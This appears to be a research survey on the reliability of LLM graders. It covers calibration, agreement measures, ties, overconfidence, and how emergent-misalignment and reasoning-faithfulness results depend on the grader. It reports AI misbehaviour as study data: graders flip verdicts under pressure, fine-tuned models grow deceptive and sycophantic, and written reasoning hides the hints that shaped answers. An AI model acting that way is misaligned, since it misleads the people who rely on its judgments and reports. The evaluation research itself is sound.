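| Grader | Probabilities given | Sycophantic transcripts | Spread | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40% for all 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cautious | 20% for 50, 60% for 50 | 10 and 30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 0% for 50, 100% for 50 | 10 and 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
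| Well informed | 10% for 60, 85% for 40 | 6 and 34 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.105 |

The cautious and overconfident graders sort the transcripts into the same two groups, so they have the same resolution. The overconfident grader has the widest spread of the four and the worst Brier score, worse even than that of the constant grader, which gives every transcript the same rating.

The well-informed grader's spread is also wider than the cautious one's, but its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For the three calibrated graders, resolution equals the square of the spread, so a wider spread is a sign of more information when the probabilities are calibrated.

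### What agreement measures reward

Most researchers compare graders with people using a single measure of agreement, and different measures favor different graders. One reason is that squared error mixes three kinds of disagreement. If *r* is the correlation with the human ratings:

average squared error = (difference in averages)² + (grader's spread − *r* × human spread)² + (1 − *r*²) × (human spread)²

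The first term is severity, the second is stretching or compression, and the third is the information the grader lacks. Rescaling the ratings can correct the first two, but not the third.

This table uses true quality instead of the human ratings. It adds two graders to the original three, one that always answers 0 and the calibrated grader with *a* = 0.8.

| Grader | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Intraclass correlation |
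|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.80 | undefined | 0 |
| Compressed | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Noisy | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Stretched | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Calibrated | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The grader that always answers 0 has the same mean absolute error as the noisy grader, though the noisy grader's scores contain information about the items. If the items were more alike, the constant grader would have the lower error. Mean absolute error can therefore favor a grader that stays near the middle. Correlation doesn't have this problem, but it is the same for the compressed, stretched and calibrated graders.

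The intraclass correlation used here measures absolute agreement, so it counts differences in severity and spread as disagreement. The stretched grader does slightly better than the compressed one on this measure but clearly worse on mean absolute error. Two researchers could therefore test these graders on the same items, use different measures, and choose different graders without either miscalculating.

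Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, show how far average error and intraclass correlation can diverge on real ratings. They compared the average rating from six graders with the average from twelve graduate students, using 25 items from each of six benchmarks. These are three of the results on a 0-to-5 scale:

| Benchmark | What raters judged | Average error, as a share of the scale | Intraclass correlation |
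|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 10.2% | 0.905 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 10.0% | 0.582 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers | 8.5% | 0.517 |

MT-Bench had the smallest average error of the six benchmarks but also the lowest intraclass correlation. Li and colleagues explain that average error can stay small even if the graders miss the differences between items. An error of 8.5% of the scale is minor if the items range from terrible to excellent, but it may be as large as the real differences if most items deserve about a 4.

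They also prefer intraclass correlation to ordinary correlation, which ignores shifts in how raters use the scale. On SummEval, ordinary correlation was fairly high and intraclass correlation much lower, which suggests that raters differed in severity or spread. But intraclass correlation also depends on how varied the items are, so a grader with 0.9 on one benchmark isn't necessarily better than a grader with 0.6 on another. The figures are also imprecise because each benchmark had only 25 items.

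When compression is so extreme that a grader gives every answer the same score, correlation can't be calculated, because that would require dividing by a spread of zero. This happened in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, where the grader gave all 15 model-written answers the same score on one dimension. The study lists that correlation as not available. The average error could still have been calculated, and it could have looked good if the human scores were close to the grader's constant score.

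A review of medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found correlations between graders and experts that ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. It recommends interpreting these correlations separately from measures of whether the graders and experts gave the same labels.

Sunkavalli's essay graders show how the choice of measure can affect which grader looks best. Of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human marks, at 0.56, and Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest, at 0.47. But both had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 216 points. They were also almost equally severe, marking on average 147 and 148 points below the human graders. By the formula above, Opus 4.6's spread must have been further from the ideal, which canceled out its higher correlation.

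Llama 4 Maverick's error was much smaller, at 165 points, although its correlation of 0.53 was lower than Opus 4.6's. Most of the difference in error came from severity, since Llama 4 Maverick's average was only 40 points below the human one. Without severity, the errors would be about 158 points for Opus 4.6 and 160 for Llama 4 Maverick. Choosing by raw error would therefore reject Opus 4.6 mainly for a fault that a researcher could correct by adding 147 points to every score.

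## Are decisive graders more often right?

The best evidence in favor of decisive graders comes from JuStRank, where Gera and colleagues had 48 graders score 63 target models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Forty of the graders were the ten language models, each in the four rating formats described earlier. The other eight were reward models, which developers train to give an answer a single quality score. Gera and colleagues then compared each grader's ranking of the targets with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

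Alpha measures a grader's decisiveness, and is above 1 when the grader's win rates are more extreme than the human ones. Alpha was above 1 for 42 of the 48 graders and reached 5.49 for GPT-4o. More decisive graders tended to rank the targets better, with a correlation of 0.55 between alpha and ranking quality.

Gera and colleagues also measured bias, meaning how unevenly a grader treated particular targets after allowing for its decisiveness. More biased graders tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56). Most graders favored Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the graders. Decisiveness and bias were almost unrelated (correlation −0.07), so decisive graders were about as likely to be biased as indecisive ones.

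### What alpha responds to

Alpha depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score. Doubling the distance of all a grader's scores from the middle would change neither its win rates nor its alpha. In the three-grader example, the compressed and stretched graders would have equal alphas as long as neither rounded its ratings. JuStRank therefore doesn't support choosing a grader with widely spread scores.

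A grader's win rates are extreme when it consistently prefers the same target across prompts. One possible reason is that its scores contain little noise. If the gap between two targets' scores is normally distributed across prompts, an 80% win rate means the average gap is 0.84 standard deviations, and a 90% win rate means it is 1.28. A grader with the same average gap but a standard deviation about a third smaller would therefore produce a 90% win rate instead of 80%.

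Another possible reason is that the grader rewards something one target does every time, such as writing long answers. Low noise makes a grader better and a consistent bias like this can make it worse, but both raise alpha.

The human win rates may also be too close to 50%, because Chatbot Arena pools votes from people with different tastes. Even a very accurate grader could therefore have an alpha above 1. The people also voted on different prompts from those the graders scored. Gera and colleagues think the large differences between graders suggest that some rely on shortcuts to recognize strong targets, but they can't rule out the other explanation.

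Their published results allow a more direct test, because the same language models appear in several formats. Eight of the ten had a higher alpha when they chose one of five labels than when they gave a number from 0 to 100. If being more decisive made a grader better, these eight should have produced better rankings with labels. Six produced worse ones, and the other two improved by 0.003 or less. Here are four of the eight, with agreement measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

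| Grader | Alpha with numbers | Alpha with labels | Agreement with numbers | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.09 | 4.76 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 5.49 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.91 | 4.61 | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.69 | 3.90 | 0.798 | 0.722 |

Within a single format, models with higher alphas ranked better. The correlation was 0.80 with numbers and 0.83 with labels, but about −0.5 among the eight reward models. The most likely explanation is that stronger language models are both more decisive and more accurate. Changing the format to make a given model more decisive didn't make it more accurate.

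The yes-or-no format also shows that bold scores for single answers don't guarantee high agreement. Nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, but its average agreement was the lowest of the four formats, at 0.68, against 0.75 for numbers. Mistral Large's agreement fell from 0.81 with labels to 0.37 with yes-or-no probabilities. When most scores are close to 1, tiny differences decide which target wins. Ranking the targets by their mean scores instead raised Mistral Large's agreement to 0.73.

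Gera and colleagues point out that extreme win rates reveal the stronger target with fewer prompts. With three prompts, a majority picks the stronger target 90% of the time if its win rate is 0.8, and 97% if it is 0.9. But a grader that consistently favors the weaker target will also produce the wrong result with fewer prompts.

All the graders in JuStRank date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these effects may differ for current models.

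### Ties in best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a program generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. Ties for the highest score are a problem because the program then has to choose at random.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this loss with 5,000 prompts and four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties. The main result is that GPT-5 had a recovery rate of 21.0%, meaning that its picks achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over random choice. For example, if the best answer has a quality of 0.90 and a random pick averages 0.74, a grader whose picks average 0.82 has a recovery rate of 50%.

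The usual check, which correlates a grader's scores with reference scores across all answers, would have missed this problem. GPT-5's correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts lead to poor answers from every model, and a grader can give those answers low scores without being able to identify the best of four answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly:

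| Method | Ties | Right when it chose | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that had been tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, the reference scores favored one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the closest pairs to 94.1% for pairs with a large difference in quality. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that didn't appear in its separate scores.

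This is a reason to prefer graders that make finer distinctions between answers, not graders that give more extreme scores. Stretching GPT-5's scores would not break any ties, since two answers that both scored 80 would still have equal scores. Landesberg tested something similar by rescaling five graders' scores to match the reference scores better, without reversing the order of any answers. The scores' correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 percentage points).

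Breaking ties doesn't always improve judgment either. When Landesberg also used answer length in the rescaling, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the adjusted scores picked the better answer less often in the pairs they separated (−3.7 points). A researcher who counted only ties would have seen an improvement and missed this drop in accuracy.

The 61.2% figure is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison also needs more requests as the number of answers grows. In Landesberg's test of best-of-four selection with a fixed budget, separate scores did better than a full set of comparisons for GPT-4.1 mini, and also for GPT-5 in a small test. Direct comparison may matter less with a better grader. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% with separate scores, compared with 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

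### Confidence and accuracy

A grader can also be decisive by expressing high confidence in its verdicts. Researchers usually use the expected calibration error to check whether that confidence matches the grader's accuracy. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. If a grader is 90% confident in every verdict and right 70% of the time, the error is 0.20.

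Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 graders on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. Each grader picked an answer and stated its confidence. The calibration errors ranged from 11.8 to 74.2 points. If a grader was overconfident in every group, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives its average confidence. The last column of this table makes that assumption:

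| Grader | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 89% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 95% |

Implied confidence was between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 graders, regardless of their accuracy. The better graders had lower calibration errors mainly because they were right more often, not because they expressed uncertainty better. A researcher could therefore have learned almost nothing about which grader was best from how sure each one sounded.

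The lowest accuracies call for some caution, because guessing between two answers should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 20.3% suggests that the scoring also counted something else as an error, such as invalid replies, so part of the gap may have little to do with overconfidence. The graders also date from 2024 and 2025, and JudgeBench is designed to be hard.

Tian and colleagues tried two other measures of confidence, and neither helped much. One was the share of a grader's ten verdicts that matched its most common verdict, and the other was the probability the model gave to its verdict. GPT-4o's calibration error was 47.1 points with the first measure and 45.1 with the second. Landesberg got better results by asking GPT-5 for the probability that one answer was better than the other. This gave a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities the model gave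 to its written verdict.

A newer or more accurate model isn't always the best choice, though newer models may be better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on answering 200 multiple-choice questions, not on grading. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than random guessing with confidence set to the chance of being right.

### Verdicts under pressure

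Another way to test confidence is to challenge a verdict and see whether the grader keeps it. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta did this with nine graders on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was safe or whether a person had written a text. They first repeated requests, added random characters to the prompt, or changed the order of arguments. On average, this reversed only 2% to 9% of a grader's verdicts.

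The researchers then argued with the graders for up to ten turns. The most effective script was a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict. By the end, graders had changed 19% to 71% of their verdicts, depending on the task. When another language model improvised the arguments, they changed about half. The paper's headline range for this condition is 62% to 91%, apparently because a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded.

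A grader's stability when unchallenged was a poor guide to its stability under challenge. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable in the first set of tests, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it kept only 51% of them when challenged. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least stable in the first set, changing 9%, and the most stable under challenge, keeping 81%. Repeat ratings like those in Bloom can therefore identify a noisy grader, but they don't measure how well its verdicts hold up under challenge.

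Graders also changed yes-or-no verdicts more easily than ratings from 1 to 5. After a single expression of mild doubt, they reversed 14.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts but moved only 0.5% of their ratings by two points or more. A forced yes or no looks more decisive than a 3 or a 4, but the grader may have been close to choosing the other answer.

When a change could be checked against a known label, 56% to 63% of changes under the scripted challenges moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% with the persuader. Changing a yes-or-no verdict makes it wrong whenever the original was right, so if a grader was right 60% of the time and changed verdicts at random, 60% of its changes would be from right to wrong. The scripted challenges may therefore have overturned right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate. If the graders' confidence had been well founded, they would have given up wrong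 verdicts more readily than right ones, and the share of changes from right to wrong would have been lower than their original accuracy.

The researchers chose difficult items, which raised the rates for scripted challenges, and they didn't test how often people would change their minds. Most graders give one verdict and never face an argument, so a more useful result for ordinary grading is that disagreement among the nine graders' first verdicts predicted which verdicts would change (an average correlation of 0.59) better than one grader's repeat ratings did (0.42).

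### Typed decision models

Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities instead of text, are typed decision models. Developers present such models as cheap graders with well-calibrated probabilities, so they are a good test of whether calibration makes a decisive grader trustworthy.

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Jev estimated the probability that a source supported a claim. Its Brier score was 0.153, clearly better than the 0.250 from always answering 50%, and its calibration error was 0.099. But its estimates were less reliable when they were close to certain. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were. It was also wrong about 10 claims that it rated as certain.

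Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models on consistency, calibration and bias together. Each model chose the better of two answers. The experimenters then changed something that shouldn't matter, for example by swapping the answers, adding an invented citation, or stating that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They counted how many verdicts changed beyond those that changed when they simply repeated the request. In one of the twelve tests they instead broke the reasoning in the better answer, so the error was failing to change the verdict. These are the results for four of the models, with the first three columns covering ordinary user questions:

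| Model | Verdicts repeated | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average bias, per 100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 4B | 100% | 65% | 0.10 | 13.4 |
| D1 | 99.8% | 75% | 0.07 | 11.7 |
| Jev | 98.2% | 78% | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| Solar Decide | 90.5% | 67% | 0.25 | 7.8 |

Neither consistency nor calibration was a sign of low bias. Kev repeated every verdict, yet it was biased in eight of the twelve tests, the most of any model. Solar was the worst calibrated, with average confidence of 90% and accuracy of 67%, but had the lowest average bias. Lukassen and colleagues warn that Solar's run-to-run noise makes its bias hard to measure, so it isn't necessarily the fairest of the eight models.

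In most tests, only 3% of verdicts with a probability above 0.9 changed, compared with 30% of those below 0.6. A researcher could therefore send low-confidence verdicts to a second grader or a person. But this would miss some errors, because rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone or adding a citation to it changed even confident verdicts. The emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

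These two results may partly reflect good judgment. The citations were fake and sometimes implausible, which is a reason to discount them. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, and clarity was one of the main differences between the original answers. Human ratings of the rewritten answers would help separate the effects of tone and clarity.

### Confidence from shared surface cues

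A grader can be calibrated and still biased, because it may rely on a feature that usually goes with quality. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs. A grader that always picks the longer one with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on those pairs. If someone pads all the worse answers until they are longer than the better ones, the grader will still be 80% confident, but it will be wrong every time.

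*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a similar pattern in graders that compare answers about images. The more informative-looking answer was the wrong one in 32% of the original pairs, and the graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the experimenters raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the graders' accuracy fell to just above chance. A rule that ignored the image and always picked the more informative-looking answer would have scored 68% on the original pairs and 50% after the change.

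Length affects graders differently. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three graders preferred padded answers (bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44), while Claude slightly preferred unpadded ones (−0.12). All four usually preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one, so they weren't judging by length alone.

Graders can also rely on length more than people do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and a panel of three language models rate how verbose 25 target models were. The panel's average ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's. Length is relevant to verbosity, but people seem to have meant more by it, such as unnecessary preambles. The three graders could agree closely with each other and still measure something slightly different from what people meant.

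Graders that rely on the same cue will also make the same confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the items where Jev made its most confident errors. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

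In some of these "errors", the human label may have been wrong and all the graders right. But Rao and Callison-Burch also found a possible shared cue in a set of long answers written by either ChatGPT or Reddit users. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human labels 68.1% of the time. No grader was significantly more accurate than that rule, although this doesn't prove that the graders used the same information.

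Adding graders improves accuracy less when they share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when graders' errors are correlated. Five graders that are each right 70% of the time would reach 84% by majority vote if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would reach only 72%, though a unanimous vote would look very decisive in either case.

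### Estimating each grader's discrimination

Graders differ in how well they separate strong and weak targets, so a ranking that combines several graders may improve if the better ones count for more. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate these differences from the graders' verdicts alone. In their model, the probability that grader *k* prefers target *i* to target *j* is:

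P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the targets' quality scores, and γₖ is the grader's discrimination. When γ is close to 0, the grader picks almost at random. When it is large, even a small difference in quality leads to a consistent preference. If two targets are one point apart, these are the probabilities for three of the graders in the study:

| Grader | γ | Probability of preferring the stronger target |
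|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.046 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.419 | 81% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 3.511 | 97% |

The method finds the quality scores and γ values that make the observed verdicts most likely. Doubling every γ and halving every quality score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the average logarithm of γ at 0. A γ value is therefore meaningful only relative to the other graders' γ values.

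Stretching a grader's scores can raise their standard deviation but not γ, because the model uses only the grader's preferences. Random choices lower γ. Ties also lower it because the model counts each tie as half a win for both targets, but removing the ties barely changed the rankings.

On Chatbot Arena data, the weighted ranking of 20 targets had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 when all ten graders counted equally. The equal-weight correlation was already very high, which left little to improve. The most visible change was that GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 (0.728 to 0.725) was far smaller than the uncertainty in each score, about 0.21.

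The benefit was larger with six weak graders and two strong ones, where weighting raised the Spearman correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. This correlation is with the same method's ranking from the full data, not with human preferences, so it mainly shows that the method can reach the same result with less data.

The method also assumes that each grader has a single γ for all tasks, so a grader that is good at judging code and poor at judging essays gets one value for both. Its mathematical guarantees require that every grader has some chance of comparing every pair of targets.

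The hardest assumption to meet is that graders' errors are independent once the model has accounted for the targets' quality and each grader's γ. Suppose three graders mostly reward length and a fourth mostly rewards accuracy. The ranking that best fits their verdicts will put the targets with the longest answers near the top. The three graders will get high γ values because they agree with that ranking, and the fourth will count for less. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the ranking but wouldn't correct it.

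Xu and colleagues say that γ measures discrimination relative to the ranking the model has learned, not correctness. They could check that ranking against Chatbot Arena's human votes, but a researcher who uses the method because there are no human ratings cannot.

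## How far do alignment findings change with the grader?

A different grader can change how common a behavior seems, which target model looks worst, or whether a safety method appears to work. These results don't always change together. For example, the measured rate of a behavior can double while the ranking of the target models stays the same.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the grader model, the prompt and the rating scale separately, so their results give a good idea of the general size of the effect. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, using three prompts and four scales, for a total of 120 set-ups per task. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, the average rating from a typical set-up was only 0.11 points away from the human average.

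Toxicity ratings moved more than sentiment ratings. Changing only the scale shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, where 0 is ambiguous. Without that scale, the average difference was only 0.07 points. Changing only the model shifted the average by up to 0.53 points for toxicity and 0.39 for sentiment. Much of the difference between models came from each model's tendency to rate either too high or too low on both tasks.

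No model was consistently closest to the human ratings. GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten in four of the twelve toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others.

In another task, the same models checked 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. Their accuracy was similar across set-ups, at 92.7% to 98.3%, but changing the model shifted "leniency", the share of a grader's errors that are wrong answers marked correct, by up to 56.1 percentage points.

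A grader with the average accuracy of 96.5% makes 21 errors in 600 answers. A shift of 56.1 points means that about 12 of those errors change from right answers marked wrong to wrong answers marked right. Each change adds two answers to the number marked correct, for a total of about 24, so the target model's reported accuracy rises by about 4 percentage points. This matters mainly when two target models have similar scores.

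The graders' real accuracy may be lower, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 set-ups agreed. A mistake that nearly all the graders shared would therefore count as correct. People decided the other 47 answers, and on those, two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Many alignment measurements are more like those 47 answers than the other 553, because the grader has no correct answer to check against.

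### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers usually measure it by asking the model open-ended questions and calculating the share of answers that a grader rates as misaligned.

The grader typically gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for coherence and one for how well the answer fits human values. Researchers drop the incoherent answers, then count those with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the result depends on these details by grading the same answers in different ways. (They are a different team from the one that built Bloom.)

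Some of the answers came from a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had trained on 5,000 harmless statements of unpopular taste in art, music and similar subjects. Others came from the same model trained on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme, and a third set came from an earlier study's model trained on legal data. These are the misalignment rates:

| Training data | Grader | Score of 30 counts as misaligned | Score of 30 doesn't count | Probability-weighted score |
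|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 42.00% | 26.87% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 9.62% | 3.72% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 12.87% | 8.02% | not available |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | 6.78% | 3.15% | 4.52% |
| Scatological | GPT-5 mini | 7.18% | 5.18% | not available |

Switching the grader from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini more than doubled the rate for unpopular tastes, from 3.72% to 8.02%. The weighted rate is 5.88% across 918 coherent answers, with a 95% sampling interval of about 4.4% to 7.4%. Both graders' rates fall outside that interval, so an error bar that covers only sampling would badly understate the uncertainty.

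Changing the cutoff from "below 30" to "30 or below" affected the rate even more than changing the grader did. On the legal data, it raised the rate by 15 percentage points, so more than a third of the answers in the higher count must have scored exactly 30. GPT-4o mini gave that many answers the same score even though it could have used any whole number from 0 to 100.

A probability-weighted score almost never equals exactly 30, so the rate in the last column is the same under both rules. That rate is more stable, but 32.71% isn't necessarily the true rate. GPT-5 mini's probabilities aren't available, so Gupta and colleagues couldn't compare the two graders on probability-weighted scores.

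The model trained on unpopular tastes had a higher rate than the one trained on scatological answers in every version. Comparisons with other studies are less secure. Gupta and colleagues point out that their weighted rates of 5.88% and 4.52% are similar to a published rate of 4.01% for a model trained on deliberately misaligned code. With GPT-4o mini's written scores and 30 excluded, the rates for both harmless datasets fall below 4.01%, but with GPT-5 mini both are above it. Whether harmless data did more damage than misaligned code therefore depends on the grader, unless someone grades all the answers the same way.

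### Emergent misalignment findings that held

Other results have held up better. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar outputs when a prompt changes slightly or when the model answers more than once. They applied these methods to models they had deliberately misaligned and measured whether the misalignment increased or decreased. GPT-4o graded the answers.

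To check the cut-off of 30, Africa and Mani took about 509,000 graded answers and recalculated the results with four other cut-offs:

| Answers count as misaligned below | Training runs that reduced misalignment | Average change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 points |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 points |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 points |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 points |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 points |

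This training reduced emergent misalignment at every cut-off, but the average size of the reduction varied by a factor of four. The choice of cut-off might therefore change a researcher's conclusion about whether the reduction is large enough to justify the training.

In the table, the results for cut-offs of 25 and 30 are identical, as are those for 35 and 40, so the five cut-offs amount to only three different tests. GPT-4o must have given almost no scores from 25 to 29 or from 35 to 39. Its scores in this range were probably nearly all exactly 20 or 30.

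Africa and Mani conclude that the training mostly removes borderline answers and leaves the worst ones. That is possible, but the change at a cut-off of 20 may be smaller because fewer answers scored that low to begin with.

The check covered 75 training runs and only one grader. In the paper's main analysis, 72% of 160 runs reduced emergent misalignment, a much less consistent result than in the check. If the 75 runs were part of the 160, the other 85 must have split about evenly between increases and decreases, and the choice of runs would matter more than the cut-off.

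In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. They trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Both graders graded every answer. The main result for each model was the average increase in misbehavior after training, as a share of the largest possible increase.

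Both graders ranked the eight models in the same order. Ministral 3 14B's score changed the most, from 0.551 with Llama to 0.579 with GPT-4.1 mini, and no other model's scores differed by more than 0.024. The graders agreed less well on single answers, with a kappa of 0.80. The identical rankings were partly luck, because Llama separated two of the Gemma models by only 0.001, which Domingues and colleagues treat as a tie.

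### Why an order can survive a change of grader

Suppose a grader flags a share *h* of the misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true misalignment rate is *p*, then:

reported rate = *h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*h* − *f*) × *p*

As long as *h* is larger than *f*, a higher true rate produces a higher reported rate. Two graders with very different *h* and *f* will therefore rank the target models in the same order, provided each grader's *h* and *f* are the same for every target. If a grader makes more mistakes on one target than on another, the order can change.

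Measuring the change between before and after training can remove even more of the grader's error. Domingues and colleagues score each behavior as (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate). If a grader catches every misaligned answer, *h* is 1, and one minus the reported rate equals (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). The factor (1 − *f*) then appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels, so false alarms don't affect the score.

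Missed cases don't cancel out. If a grader catches 80% of misaligned answers with no false alarms, and the old rate was close to zero, the score will be about 80% of its true value. But every model's score falls by a similar proportion, so the ranking again stays the same.

### Faithfulness of written reasoning

The ranking of the models did change with the grader in a test of whether models' written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reveals what influenced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a classifier checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

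Three classifiers labeled the same 10,276 cases and found faithful reasoning in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of them. The classifiers with the highest and lowest rates must have labeled at least 1,325 cases differently. The ranking of the models also depended on the classifier.

By the formula above, classifiers whose error rates were the same for every model would have agreed on the ranking. At least one of them must have been more generous to some models than to others. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, if the classifiers define faithfulness differently. Suppose one classifier accepts any mention of the hint, and another requires the model to say that it relied on the hint:

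| Model | Mentions the hint | Says it relied on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 40% |
| Q | 70% | 60% |

P is more faithful by the looser definition and Q by the stricter one. Human labels wouldn't show which ranking is right until the labelers had chosen between the definitions.

This example also shows why spread is a poor guide for yes-or-no labels. If a share *p* of the labels is "yes", their standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which depends only on the rate and is largest at 50%. The standard deviations for the three classifiers are 0.44, 0.38 and 0.46. A researcher who chose the widest spread would pick the classifier that reported 69.7%, only because that rate is closest to 50%.

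### Safety graders and human labels

Domingues and colleagues checked their graders by having one person label 425 answers without seeing the graders' scores. They deliberately included many difficult cases, such as refusals and answers on which earlier graders had disagreed. Llama 3.1 70B's judgments of whether an answer was misaligned had a kappa of 0.74 with the human labels, and GPT-4.1 mini's had a kappa of 0.62.

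After adjusting for the oversampling of difficult cases, Domingues and colleagues estimated kappas of 0.59 and 0.53 between the two graders and the human labeler. These estimates are rough, because the adjustment leaves them with about as much information as 35 ordinary labels. Still, both are well below the kappa of 0.80 between the two graders. The graders may share mistakes, in which case their identical rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. Only one person labeled the cases, so some of the disagreement may also come from human mistakes.

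The graders' agreement with the human labels varied between behaviors. For deception, the kappas were only 0.44 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, though each comes from about 22 answers. This matters because deception was the behavior that increased most for nine of the thirteen datasets. The two graders agree on which models changed most overall, but the evidence that the change was mainly in deception is weaker.

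The effect of grading errors on a reported rate depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose a safety grader catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

| True rate of unsafe answers | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7.6% |
| 6% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 60% | 56.0% |

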